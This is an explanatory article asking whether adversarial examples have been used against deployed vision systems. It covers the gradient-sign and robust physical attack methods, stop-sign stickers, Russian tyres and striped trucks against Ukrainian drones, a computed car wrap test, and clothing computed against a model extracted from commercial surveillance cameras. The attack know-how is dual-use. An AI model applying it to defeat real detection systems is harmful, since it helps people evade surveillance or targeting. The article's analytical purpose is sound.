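# Have Adversarial Examples Been Used in Real Attacks on Machine Perception?

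## What an adversarial example is and what would count as a confirmed attack

An adversarial example is an input that someone has computed to cause a machine-learning model to make a mistake. As of December 2026, there is no publicly confirmed case of a criminal or a state using one against a camera, lidar or face-recognition system in service. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates early attacks on the simple classifiers in spam filters to 2004. In 2013, Szegedy et al. and Biggio et al. separately found an effective way to compute such inputs using the model's own mathematics, and Szegedy's group named them adversarial examples.

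The first adversarial examples against image models were image files that researchers fed directly into the model. Someone who wants to fool a car or a surveillance camera can rarely do that. They usually have to change a real object, such as a sign or a jacket, and can't control how the camera records it.

### From pixels to a decision

A perception model is trained to turn data from cameras, lidar or similar sensors into a judgement such as "truck" or "this is person A". A camera delivers each picture as a grid of numbers for brightness and colour. The model multiplies those numbers by weights, which are set during training, and adds up the products. A deep neural network repeats this over many layers, with a simple non-linear step between layers. The result is a score, and the software reports a truck if the score is above a threshold chosen by the designers. A lower threshold catches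 more trucks but also causes more false alarms. An attacker only needs to move the score across the threshold, which doesn't require ruining the picture.

Call the picture x, its true label y, and the model's error J, a number that grows as the output gets worse. The attacker looks for the change d that

maximises J(x + d, y), with no pixel changing by more than ε.

If the limit ε is small, a person looking at an altered picture of a truck still sees a truck. Without a limit the problem is trivial, since anyone can swap the picture for one of a tree.

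Most methods find d using the gradient, a list of numbers that measure how the error changes when each part of the input changes slightly. The quickest method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014), computes the gradient once, then raises each pixel by ε if its gradient entry is positive and lowers it by ε if the entry is negative. Slower methods take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

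An attacker's method depends on their access to the model. An attacker with full access, including the weights, can calculate the gradient directly. One with query access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, but can use these to search for a harmful change, typically in fewer than 1,000 queries according to NIST. An attacker can also attack a surrogate model of their own and hope the result works on the target. It often does, because different models tend to misread the same examples.

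A toy example shows how much the calculation helps an attacker. A detector's score is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel values, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), with every weight either +0.01 or −0.01. The detector reports a truck when the score is above 0, and a certain photograph of a truck scores 1.0. The attacker may change each pixel by 0.02, about five of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. Because they know the weights, they can darken every pixel with a positive weight and brighten every pixel with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002. Together, the 10,000 changes lower it by 2.0, to −1.0, so the detector no longer reports a truck.

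If every pixel instead shifts by the same 0.02 in a random direction, roughly half the shifts lower the score and half raise it, so they nearly cancel. The remaining imbalance grows only with the square root of the number of pixels. Here it is around 100 × 0.0002 = 0.02, which moves the score to around 0.98 or 1.02. Each pixel changes by as much as before, but the effect on the score is a hundred times smaller, which is why optimisation matters so much when the change has to stay small.

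Goodfellow and colleagues give the general rule for the damage as ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, so the damage grows with the size of the picture even though no single pixel changes more. They tested a linear model that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% with an ε of 0.25, which is large but left the digits readable. They also tested whether training on random noise would protect a network as well as training on computed examples. A network without special training misread 89.4% of the computed examples. Training on computed examples cut that to 17.9%, while training on random noise of the same size left it at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise.

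The sum is exact for a linear model but only suggestive for a deep one. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks fail because they also behave almost linearly around any given picture. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports evidence against this. In its tests, the original picture and its adversarial version fell in different linear regions of the network, and the path between them was less linear than a path in a random direction. The explanation is therefore disputed, although the attack does work.

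A large painted pattern can defeat a detector without anyone having calculated it. Suppose the truck photograph is mostly mid-grey and somebody repaints every pixel black or white at random, a shift of 0.5 instead of 0.02. The typical effect on the toy detector's score is now 0.5, and about one such pattern in 44 would take the score from 1.0 to below zero. Bold paint can also produce an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data, and a model's output on such an input is unreliable whatever the painter intended. The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) reports that repeated black-and-white stripes can upset the algorithms that estimate the distance from a camera to an obstacle. So when a vivid pattern defeats a detector, as may happen with the striped Russian trucks in Ukraine that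 Chapple describes in *Zebra Trucks*, its success alone is poor evidence that anyone computed the pattern.

### Getting the pattern through a camera

Printing and photographing a picture blurs it, shifts its colours and changes its size, and it was not obvious that a pattern of tiny adjustments would survive. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, tried the simplest thing. They printed clean and altered images on an office printer, photographed the sheets with a phone under ordinary indoor light, cropped the photographs automatically and gave them to a standard image classifier. With the one-step method and a limit of 16 brightness levels out of 255, the classifier got 79.8% of the clean photographs right and 36.4% of the altered ones. (Theirs was the first such work to appear publicly, though by their own account Sharif and colleagues had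 already submitted a paper on printed eyeglass frames that fool face recognition.)

The subtlest attack reduced accuracy to 1.0% on the original image files. Accuracy on the same kind of image was 60.0% after printing and photographing, compared with 71.1% for clean photographs. The cruder one-step attack lost almost none of its effect in this process. Printing and photographing remove fine adjustments that depend on exact pixel values.

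The remedy was to put the camera into the calculation. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, replaced the single picture with a whole range of conditions. Let t stand for one way of viewing the object: a particular angle, distance, lighting and amount of camera noise. The attacker now looks for the change d that

maximises the average of J(t(x + d), y) over many t, with the visible change kept small.

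In practice, the program draws a fresh batch of simulated views at each step, computes the gradient for each, and moves in the direction that helps on average. To get a particular wrong answer, the attacker maximises that answer's score instead. Athalye and colleagues 3D-printed a toy turtle with a shell pattern computed to make a classifier label it a rifle. Of 100 photographs from various viewpoints, the classifier labelled 82 as a rifle, 16 as another wrong object and 2 as a turtle. A baseball designed to be labelled an espresso succeeded in 59 of 100 photographs.

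An adversarial pattern has to change the input more to work under a wider range of conditions, so one that works from across a street in any weather will generally be easier for people to notice than one that works on a desk.

### Five tests for a real attack

Demonstrations like these tend to be retold as real incidents. The introduction to NIST's taxonomy lists among "well-known cases" stop signs that models misclassified as speed-limit signs, and people in glasses whom systems misidentified "in high-security settings". The taxonomy later describes both as attacks that researchers proposed, but a reader of the introduction could easily think they had actually happened to someone.

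A confirmed attack on machine perception has to pass five tests, and no public case known so far passes all of them:

1. Optimised. The attacker produced the input by a search or calculation against a model, whether with gradients, repeated queries or a surrogate. A wig, a mask or a coat of paint chosen by eye is improvised evasion, however well it works.
2. Hostile. A criminal or a state used it against the system's operator. Lawful deception in war counts. A researcher's demonstration, which has no victim, does not.
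3. Deployed. The target was a system in service, not a model on a laboratory computer.
4. Aimed at perception. The input misled the model through its sensor. GPS spoofing fails here because it works on a radio signal, and so does an injection attack, in which a fraudster replaces the camera's feed with a prepared video and never deceives the camera at all.
5. Confirmed. A court, an official body, the operator or a technical investigation has established the use and identified the method.

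The tests pick out one kind of attack because it needs its own defences. An operator can counter a popular disguise by adding pictures of it to the training data, but an attacker who computes patterns can compute new ones against the retrained model. The tests don't measure harm, and an improvised disguise that gets a thief past a face check does more damage than a turtle made in a lab to fool a classifier.

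A confirmed attack must involve a deployed system because fooling a model alone does not show that the whole system would have done anything wrong. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) point out in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that a model is one component of a larger system. Other software prepares the model's input and may process its output before the system acts. A car, for example, may compare several frames before it brakes.

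Optimisation is also hard to confirm, because a finished sticker contains little evidence of how someone designed it. Without a confession or the attacker's code, an investigator would have to show that the pattern works far better against a particular model than arbitrary patterns of the same size and contrast do.

### The stop-sign stickers of 2017

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) gave the best-known demonstration in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They had full access to the model because they had built it themselves. It was a small classifier, trained on the 17 most common signs in an American dataset, and it was 91% accurate. Their program averaged the error over real photographs of a stop sign at different distances, angles and lighting, and over artificial crops and changes of brightness. It confined the change to a few patches in the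 areas of the sign that a first run had shown to be sensitive, and it penalised colours that a printer can't reproduce. The result was a set of black and white stickers that people would take for graffiti or street art.

In a stationary test, they photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60 degrees off centre. In a drive-by test, they mounted a smartphone on a car, started filming about 250 feet from the sign, drove towards it at up to 20 miles an hour and classified every tenth frame. An attack succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong answer they had chosen, which was a speed limit of 45, or of 80 for a second classifier trained mostly on German signs.

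| Attack | Classifier | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster covering the sign | American signs | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract stickers | American signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti-style stickers | American signs | 66.67% | not given |
| Abstract stickers | German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

Some of those successes were narrow. With the abstract stickers viewed from 5 feet away at 45 degrees, the classifier gave "speed limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "stop" 0.31. A more serious limitation is that the researchers cropped every image to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they later cropped more loosely, the stickers produced the chosen answer 70% of the time on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. Counting any wrong answer, the rates were 90% and 100%.

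A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, such as a closely cropped sign. A car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a full street scene, draw a box around it and label the box. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the same pictures and videos, shared by Eykholt's team. Both found the altered stop signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu and colleagues suspected that close cropping had removed most of the effect of distance and angle, and that a detector's boxes disrupt the pattern because they are never quite centred and so place it slightly differently each time. The classifiers also worked on images only 32 pixels square, where altering a few pixels has a large effect.

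That objection was fair in 2017 but no longer holds. Lu and colleagues claimed only that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, and by December of that year Eykholt and colleagues had published a note on an improved version of their method that did so. More recently, *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025) describes a road test in which a pedestrian wore a patterned sheet of A4 paper on the chest while a phone filmed from inside a vehicle. The detector found the person with a confidence above 0.9 when the sheet was blank, but missed the person entirely when it carried the pattern. The test covered only close range, and the paper acknowledges that conditions could not be strictly controlled.

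In *Three Paper Thursday*, Shepherd reviewed the printed images, the stop signs and the reply from Lu's group, and wanted more credible evidence before anyone called such attacks an imminent threat. That caution is better justified than his complaint that Eykholt and colleagues had altered their training data without explaining the specific changes. The complaint seems harsh, since their paper does say that they kept the 17 most common American signs and swapped American stop signs into the German set.

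The stop-sign experiment fully passes only one of the five tests, the one on optimisation. The stickers worked through a camera, but the researchers cropped the images by hand, doing a step that any real perception system has to do itself. They had no victim, and they tested the stickers on their own classifiers, which were not controlling a car. The paper documents its method, but there was no hostile use for a court or an investigator to confirm.

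## Russian tyres and striped paint against machine vision in Ukraine

Eykholt's team computed their stickers but did not use them to attack anyone. In the war in Ukraine, Russian forces have laid car tyres on parked bombers and painted stripes on supply trucks, against an enemy that does put machine vision on its weapons. There is no sign, however, that anyone computed the tyre layout or the stripe pattern.

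### Tyres on bombers

The tyres appeared around August 2023. The Aviationist's *Satellite Imagery Shows Russian Tu-95 Bomber Covered With Car Tires* (2023) described pictures of Engels-2 air base, roughly 700 km from the Ukrainian border. Tyres covered the wings and a small part of the upper fuselage of at least one Tu-95, a large strategic bomber.

Saudi Gazette's *Russia is covering aircraft with car tires to protect them*, a reprint of a CNN story, collected several guesses from outsiders about the reason. One analyst thought the tyres might stop fragments from an explosion overhead. Francisco Serra-Martins, of a company whose drones Ukrainian forces have flown, thought they might reduce the aircraft's heat signature, though an infrared camera would still detect the aircraft. A NATO official believed the tyres were meant to protect against drones but did not know whether they would work.

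The defence news site TWZ proposed another explanation, that the tyres protected the bombers from cruise missiles. Some missiles compare the view from an infrared camera with a stored picture of the target in the last part of their flight. Tyres break up the outline of the wings in infrared, which makes the match worse. Russia had also recovered a fairly intact Storm Shadow, a British-French missile that Ukraine fires, and Russian engineers would have wanted to study its seeker. TWZ thought this was the most likely explanation but allowed that there could be others, and it had no proof that Ukraine's long-range drones found their targets in the same way.

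A year later, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, the American military headquarters for the Middle East, seemed to settle the matter. Speaking at CSIS, a Washington think tank, on 13 September 2024, she gave a "classic unclassified example": when somebody puts tyres on a plane's wings, a lot of computer-vision models looking for the plane from above have difficulty identifying it (CSIS, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, 2024).

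Moore was discussing how slowly armed forces update their models. A model updated twice a year can't keep up with an enemy who starts covering things with tarpaulins. If retraining takes six months, she said, the enemy will put something else on the wings the next day. She wanted ordinary users to be able to label new pictures and retrain the model themselves.

The remark is good evidence that a senior official regarded tyres as a known problem for many computer-vision models, but of little else. Moore named no country, aircraft type, weapon or test, gave no error rate, and didn't discuss why Russia had laid the tyres. She very probably had the Tu-95s in mind, but *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) goes too far in treating her words as confirmation that Russia meant to confuse image-matching seekers. Moore was talking about models trained on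 labelled images, and a seeker that compares the scene with a stored picture need not contain a learned model. Tyres might well trouble both, but her remark is evidence only about the trained models.

Even on the most generous reading, the tyres don't meet the optimisation criterion. Someone could in principle search for the arrangement of tyres that most degrades a particular detector's performance, but these accounts contain no evidence that anyone did, and the effect Moore described doesn't require it.

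On 1 June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia by truck and launched them close to several bomber bases. The attack looked like a test of the tyres against machine vision. Forecast International's *Ukraine Strikes Russian Bomber Fleet in Elaborate Drone Plot* (2025) mentions footage of tyres stacked on the wings of some of the aircraft. CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank, mentions reports that Ukraine had used images of Russian aircraft types in its own museums to train algorithms for at least part of the attack. The Ukrainian journalist Yurii Butusov says in Euromaidan Press' *At least 150 AI-guided Ukrainian drones strike 41 Russian aircraft* that some of the drones used auto-targeting.

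But if a person steered a drone onto a tyre-covered wing, the strike isn't evidence of whether the tyres would have fooled a model, and it was unclear how the drones were guided. TWZ pointed out at the time that they could have used nearby human pilots, preset coordinates or image matching. Forecast International noted that some drones took their time and picked out the most vulnerable point on the aircraft, but a patient pilot would do that and a well-trained algorithm might too.

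### Stripes on supply trucks

The trucks are a better case because their link to machine vision is much closer. In spring 2026, Ukraine stepped up drone strikes on Russian supplies as far as 200 km behind the front. The Belarusian news site Charter 97, in *The Russian Military Has Started Repainting Military Equipment "under Zebra Color"* (2026), cites an open-source count of more than 60 trucks burned on two highways in three weeks of May.

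One of the weapons was the Hornet, an American-made polystyrene drone that reportedly costs $6,000. According to the US-funded broadcaster RFE/RL, its software may flag an object, an operator selects it, and the drone flies itself into the target. Jamming can cut the radio link between pilot and drone, but a drone using machine vision doesn't need the link for this last step.

Photographs of oddly painted trucks began to circulate at the end of May. In *Russia Revives WWI Dazzle Camouflage to Evade Ukrainian AI Drones*, Khomenko traces one of them to a 30 May report by the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express. The trucks were Urals and KamAZes, which are ordinary heavy army trucks. Newdick distinguishes two designs, one of fairly straight zebra stripes and one of swirling, leaf-like shapes. Both cover most of the truck's exterior, including the wheels and tyres.

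*"Zebra" vs. Hornet UAV* (2026), published on the Russian site www1.ru, says the army adapted the scheme to counter the Hornet's optics, but cites only "available information". Russian military bloggers gave the same explanation. Neither source is an official statement, but the explanation is easy to believe because the pattern makes little sense as a way to hide a truck from people. James Patton Rogers, a drone-warfare specialist at Cornell University, told France 24 that the aim was "almost certainly" to complicate drone targeting. Modern Ghana reprinted the France 24 article as *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in 'zebra' camouflage* (2026).

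Nearly every account compares the trucks with the dazzle camouflage that the British artist Norman Wilkinson devised for warships in 1917. The comparison is a little misleading. Dazzle paint worked on a submarine officer looking through a periscope, who had to estimate a ship's course and speed in order to aim a torpedo. He could see the ship perfectly well. Newdick thinks the same basic principle is at work on the trucks. Defense Express, as Khomenko reports it, objects that target-recognition software doesn't rely on those measurements, and that seems right. A recognition model has to decide what the object is. (Stripes can also upset software that judges distance from a single camera, as the University of Florida group found, and that would be closer to what Wilkinson had in mind. Nobody has shown that the Hornet depends on such software.)

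### How an unfamiliar pattern lowers the score

Developers train a detector on many labelled pictures, and it learns which features tend to go with each label. Geert De Cubber, a specialist in autonomous systems at Belgium's military academy, told RFE/RL that these features include colours, patterns and textures. In Ukraine, obvious ones would be forest-green paint and the letter Z that Russian forces put on their vehicles. Training doesn't require the detector to identify trucks by their shape. If nearly every Russian truck in the pictures is green, the detector learns to treat green as evidence of a Russian truck.

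To illustrate how stripes can affect such a detector, suppose it reports a truck whenever its confidence reaches 0.6, and it gives an ordinary green KamAZ 0.9. The outline contributes 0.4, the wheels and cab 0.2, and the plain green surface 0.3. Real networks don't add up evidence this neatly, but the direction of the effect is the same.

Now somebody paints the truck in black and white stripes. The plain green surface is gone, so it no longer contributes its 0.3. The stripes also add dozens of strong edges across the body, which make the edge between truck and road stand out less, and the outline contributes only 0.25. Because the stripes run across the wheels too, the wheels and cab contribute 0.1. The total is 0.35, and the software reports nothing. The camera has still recorded the truck accurately, and a person looking at the same frame would see a truck with strange paint.

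Military developers may deliberately train their models to recognise only a narrow set of targets, to protect civilians, even though this makes the models easier to fool with paint. De Cubber gives the example of a detector trained on military buses, which must not classify school buses as targets.

Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told RFE/RL that the paint pushes the vehicles "out of distribution". He repeated the point in July in the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab's *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), explaining that striped trucks are unlikely to appear in a model's training data, so the model may not recognise them.

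Under this explanation, the painter doesn't need to know anything about the detector. He is betting only that the people who built it never photographed a striped truck. Unlike someone who computes a pattern, he can't work out which changes will lower the detector's score. His stripes may lower it, raise it or leave it unchanged, and he won't know which unless he tests them.

The line is less clear when patterns are tested. If a Russian unit painted ten trucks in ten different ways, filmed them from a drone, ran the film through a detector and kept the pattern with the lowest scores, that would be a crude search against a model. It would pass the test of optimisation, whereas picking stripes because they look confusing would not.

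### Heat, human operators and retraining

Paint changes how a truck looks in visible light but does little to hide the engine's heat. Branka Marijan, a researcher at the Canadian peace-research organisation Project Ploughshares, told France 24 that Ukrainian drones reportedly combine ordinary and thermal cameras, and that dazzle paint would offer very little protection if the thermal camera does most of the detecting. Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence think tank, was more cautious. He thought the paint's effect depends on how a drone combines the two kinds of camera, and on whether the paint itself reduces the heat signature or is used with thermal camouflage.

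A spokesman for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's defence-technology programme, told RFE/RL that a human always authorises a strike, and Humphreys's laboratory noted in July that remote operators still flew the drones. Paint could therefore help only during the search for targets. An operator supervising several drones at once may rely on the software to point out targets and miss a truck it never flags.

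If the operator happens to look at the right screen, the stripes put the driver in more danger. Newdick argues that the paint is worthwhile only where Ukrainians are unlikely to see it, even through a camera. He adds that Ukraine could train a drone to look for the stripes. Nothing else on the battlefield looks like them, and anything painted with them is Russian.

Developers usually respond to out-of-distribution inputs by retraining the model, but people disagree about how quickly this works. Humphreys thinks a classifier would need thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which the Russians could change the paint and start the cycle again. Not all of those images need to come from the front, since developers can draw stripes onto trucks in existing pictures. Marijan warns that a model trained too heavily on one pattern may start flagging a logo on a civilian van or something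 printed on a building.

So the paint helps only until the drones' next update, which might take six months in the kind of organisation Moore was complaining about. At the same CSIS event her host, Gregory Allen, passed on a colleague's view that models used in Ukraine have to change every week because Russian tactics do. Paint is cheap enough that even a few weeks of benefit might justify the effort. RFE/RL suggests that the swirling design may already be a second round, though two designs appearing within days of each other could just as easily be the work of two different units.

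### Did the stripes work?

Ukraine's most direct answer came from Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a drone regiment. On 3 June 2026 he said on Army TV that the paint would "not prevent us in any way" from burning the vehicles, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia's "Zebra" Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says* (2026). He gave no figures, and he would have had reason to say this even if the stripes were causing problems, because admitting it would have encouraged Russia to paint more vehicles.

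Doubts from the Russian side deserve more weight, since Russian military bloggers have no obvious motive to criticise their own army's idea. Charter 97 quotes several of them. The Two Majors channel joked that the stripes would help only if the KamAZ were driving in a herd of zebras. The Military Informant channel wrote that the stripes were unlikely to affect current algorithms, but that only practical use would show whether they worked.

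Two Majors also reported showing the camouflage to three general-purpose chatbots, Perplexity, Gemini and Grok. All three easily identified the truck and even commented on the camouflage. This is weak evidence about the Hornet, because such chatbots run on large computers and were trained on an enormous variety of pictures, probably including many of zebras and dazzle ships. A $6,000 drone has to run much smaller software, and it sees a moving truck from the air. The test does show that the stripes don't hide the truck from a model with broad enough training. Two Majors also said that the Hornet's more primitive vision would cope as well, but they had not tested it.

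The Brave1 spokesman said that Russian forces were continuously testing new camouflage and that Ukraine was continuously adapting, but he declined to comment on the specifics. He may have been hinting that the paint caused some difficulty, or he may have been giving a routine answer.

In July, Humphreys still based his comments on what a model's training data is likely to contain, and he offered no measured drop in performance. His argument gives good reason to expect some loss of confidence in a detector not trained on stripes, but it doesn't establish whether the loss was large enough to save a truck.

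Video of burning striped trucks would not show whether the stripes work, because Ukraine publishes footage of its hits but not its misses, and a person rather than software may have chosen the target in any given clip. A fair comparison would need the loss rates of striped and plain trucks on the same roads in the same weeks, or the confidence scores from the drones' software. Both armies have good reason to keep such figures secret. Footage or test results from the second half of 2026, especially in Russian or Ukrainian, could still change this assessment.

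### Decoys for automated classifiers

Stripes are supposed to make a model miss a real truck. Russia has also tried decoys, which should make a model report a target that isn't there. In 2023 somebody painted the shape of a Tu-95 on the tarmac at Engels. Satellite pictures showed real tyres lying across the painted wing and fuselage, just as on the real bomber parked beside it.

TWZ thought the tyres were meant to make the decoy look more realistic. That seems right, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that tyres confuse recognition software. If tyres make a model less likely to recognise a real bomber, they should also make it less likely to mistake a painted one for a real one. Perhaps the decoy was meant for human analysts, or for a missile carrying a recent reference picture. Or perhaps nobody at Engels had thought about how the two measures would interact. None of these possibilities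 suggests that anyone had tested the arrangement on a model.

The best-documented decoys fool radar. *Deception in Mass Autonomous Warfare* (Maurin, 2026) describes the Gerbera and Parodiya drones that Russia sends over alongside armed ones. Each carries a lens that reflects radar strongly enough for the drone to pass as an armed Shahed. A decoy costs less than $10,000, while a Western interceptor missile costs from several hundred thousand dollars to several million. These decoys imitate a real target's signal, which requires no knowledge of a learned model.

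Maurin, who served in a command post at Pokrovsk in eastern Ukraine, wants armies to go further and aim their deceptions at the whole automated chain that senses, classifies and decides. He expects that a new decoy might work only for a short time, until the other side obtains confirmed examples to train on, much as Humphreys predicts for paint. Maurin founded a company that develops decoys, so he has an interest in the idea. At Pokrovsk he watched Russian soldiers react to a fake radio call, but he calls the effect on automated classifiers "my proposal, not an observed result".

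### What a computed pattern would look like

If someone had computed the truck patterns, the most likely sign would be the same shapes in the same places on several trucks. A computed pattern is only useful if the painters copy it accurately, so they would probably use a stencil or a printed film. The published photographs show two quite different designs. Newdick can't tell whether the white went on over black paint or directly onto the dark green, and he regards the schemes as improvised.

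Matching copies of a pattern would not prove that it was computed, though, because an army can mass-produce a pattern that an officer drew by eye. A rough finish doesn't rule out computation either, since the computed stop-sign stickers of 2017 looked like graffiti.

Design documents, software from a captured workshop or recordings of patterns being tested on a detector would be far stronger evidence. Newdick, RFE/RL and the Russian bloggers mention none of these. Without such evidence, an investigator could still run photographs of the trucks through a range of public detectors. If the pattern caused errors mainly in one model and its close relatives, the result would be worth following up.

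### Computed camouflage as a product and in a test

Companies have begun to offer camouflage against machine vision. Corvus Defence, a start-up in Riga, is developing Velcro inserts for soldiers' clothing that carry what it calls adversarial visual noise, in the style of a QR code or barcode. Soldiers could swap the inserts as enemy vision models change. The company also proposes using patterns to help friendly drones recognise their own side.

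Corvus advertises a European patent, EP 4 703 672 A1, published on 4 March 2026, but the A1 marks a published application. A granted European patent has a B. In either case, a patent office does not test whether camouflage works on a battlefield. Corvus's website gives no detection rates and does not explain how the company creates its patterns. Corvus is seeking €30,000, and its plan still lists the first batch of prototypes and the field tests as things to do. The product is still in development, and nobody has shown that a soldier has worn it in combat. Patterns of this kind also tend to stand out to the human eye, so they might make a soldier easier for people to spot.

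The most informative evidence on computed vehicle camouflage comes from a test in a car park, not from combat. In *Does Adversarial Camouflage Really Work on Real Objects?*, Di, Cai and colleagues (2026) wrapped an entire civilian saloon, a Peugeot 307, in a computed pattern. Earlier tests had mostly used computer simulations and toy-sized models, and those on real vehicles had mainly used stickers or strips.

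The pattern came from earlier work, in which the designers had optimised it against the detector YOLOv3 on a 3D computer model of a different car. To refit it, Di and colleagues matched up the bonnet, doors, roof and boot of the two cars, rescaled each region separately and blended the seams. The pattern was also sized for a 1:24 scale model, so they enlarged it with a neural network that fills in fine detail. They checked that a printer could reproduce the colours and printed the result on matt plastic film, because shiny film would have reflected the sun and obscured the pattern.

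They then photographed the car outdoors, bare and wrapped, with its nose pointing north, south, east and west in turn. They walked round it at two distances and also took pictures from a rooftop about two storeys up, for a total of 394 images. Six public detectors, none of them retrained, looked for the car in these pictures. A detection counted if its confidence was at least 0.25. The miss rate is the share of cars that the detector failed to find:

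| Detector | Miss rate, bare car | Miss rate, wrapped car |
|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 3.87% | 17.00% |
| YOLOv8 | 4.66% | 10.50% |
| YOLO11 | 4.39% | 7.35% |
| RT-DETR | 0.00% | 2.50% |
| SSD | 14.10% | 12.70% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.60% | 10.40% |

The pattern impaired YOLOv5 most, the tested detector most closely related to the model the designers had attacked, and impaired newer YOLO versions progressively less. An investigator would look for this kind of unevenness, although newer detectors may simply be better. SSD and Faster R-CNN missed the wrapped car less often than the bare one. The two sets of photographs were taken about a week apart, so differences in light and camera position could explain some of these changes, in either direction.

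The same kind of attack worked much better in simulation, where it raised YOLOv5's miss rate from 28.78% to 59.50% and RT-DETR's from 13.09% to 63.27%. Di and colleagues attribute its weaker effect outside simulation to refitting and enlarging the pattern, changing light, and the robustness of detectors trained on very large image collections. Detectors could also still recognise the car by its windows, wheels and headlights, which had no film on them, whereas the Russian painters did cover the wheels.

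Even in the worst result, where YOLOv5 misses the wrapped car 17% of the time, a drone can look more than once. If the misses were independent, three looks in a row would all fail about once in 200 attempts (0.17 × 0.17 × 0.17 ≈ 0.005). In practice, repeated misses are more likely than this, because a drone approaching from one side keeps seeing the same panels. The detection threshold of 0.25 is also lenient. In one picture the pattern cut the confidence from 0.90 to 0.74, which still counted as a detection but would not have been enough for a weapon that required 0.8 before acting.

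The camouflage seems to have worked less well at dusk. In another 200 pictures, taken between late afternoon and twilight, YOLOv5 missed the wrapped car only 7.6% of the time. Di and colleagues think that poor light hides the fine texture from the camera, so the detector has only the outline to go on, which the film doesn't change.

The overhead view matters most for a truck under a drone, but they tested it least. They took 26 pictures with a small drone, and various detectors labelled the car a snowboard, a mobile phone or a bottle. They suggest that an overhead camera sees mainly the patterned roof and few of the parts that usually identify a car. That is plausible, but they give no miss rate for these pictures and no comparison with the car without the pattern from the same height. Public detectors learn mostly from photographs taken near the ground, so some might have mislabelled an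 ordinary car roof too.

Di and colleagues also never photographed the car in zebra stripes or in random blotches of the same contrast, only bare and in its computed pattern. A test with stripes would have been the most relevant to the Russian trucks. Some of the rise from 3.87% to 17.00% may have come from the calculation and some from the car looking unlike anything in the training pictures. Comparing the computed pattern with one drawn by eye would have shown how much the calculation added.

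## Computed patterns worn or driven past surveillance cameras

There is no evidence that anyone computed the stripes on Russian trucks, but artists, researchers and clothing sellers have computed patterns to defeat surveillance cameras, and the public can buy some of them. These patterns pass the test of optimisation, but it is harder to say whether anyone has used one as a hostile act.

In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a printed patch to hide a person from a detector and warned that intruders might hold one up in front of a camera.

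### Swearingen's search for a universal pattern

Bill Swearingen, a security professional from Kansas City, runs a research project called DarkCogswell and sells clothes based on it under the name noRecognition. He launched the clothes in August 2026 at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. He had asked for $5,000 in crowdfunding. By 4 September, 1,138 people had pledged $194,103, according to *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026).

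hamradio.my's *DarkCogswell* (2026), a blogger's summary of the project's documentation, describes two ways of searching. One group of computers uses gradients to adjust a texture until a detector's score falls. Another breeds patterns, keeping the ones that work best and varying them. Swearingen ran 31.7 million digital tests in all, as Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* (2026) reports. Most of the patterns are repeating tiles, because a tailor will cut the cloth and a camera will see only part of the garment, so any part of it has to work.

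The project tests its patterns on 11 models. Five detect people, four detect faces, and two compare a face with stored identities. Because these tasks differ, a shirt that hides its wearer from a person detector may do nothing against a system that searches the image directly for faces.

Ten of the models are public. The eleventh is a person detector that Swearingen extracted from the built-in software of commercial surveillance cameras in service. It is probably the model file that rawveg describes from Flock Safety, an American company whose cameras read number plates in thousands of communities. Swearingen doesn't need a surrogate model because he can compute a pattern against the same weights that the camera uses, at least until Flock changes them.

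According to hamradio.my, patterns on a garment covering the whole body made the model extracted from the real camera miss the wearer in 148 of 240 simulated tests, or 61.7%. The public version of YOLOv5 was easier to fool, missing the wearer 90% of the time. A camera also captures a passer-by in more than one frame. If the misses were independent, the extracted model would miss the wearer in five frames in a row only about 9% of the time (0.617⁵ ≈ 0.09), though, as with the Peugeot, the true figure would be higher.

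Swearingen scores every pattern against a plain black garment of the same size and shape, a comparison that Di and colleagues' car test lacked. In the summary's example, a detector misses a person in black 10% of the time and a person in the pattern 65% of the time, so he credits the pattern with only the 55-percentage-point difference. This removes the effect of covering the body, but not the effect of wearing something strange. For that he would need a third garment with a bold pattern drawn by eye. His early failures suggest that not every busy shirt works, since he tried shirts covered in text and shirts covered in dozens of human faces before he settled on dense geometric noise.

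The brand promises patterns that scramble all 11 models, but he told Fast Company Middle East that he was still searching for one pattern that works across many models at once. "Beating a single model is a solved problem for me," he said. A pattern that beats only one model is of little use to a buyer, who can't know which model is behind each camera in a city.

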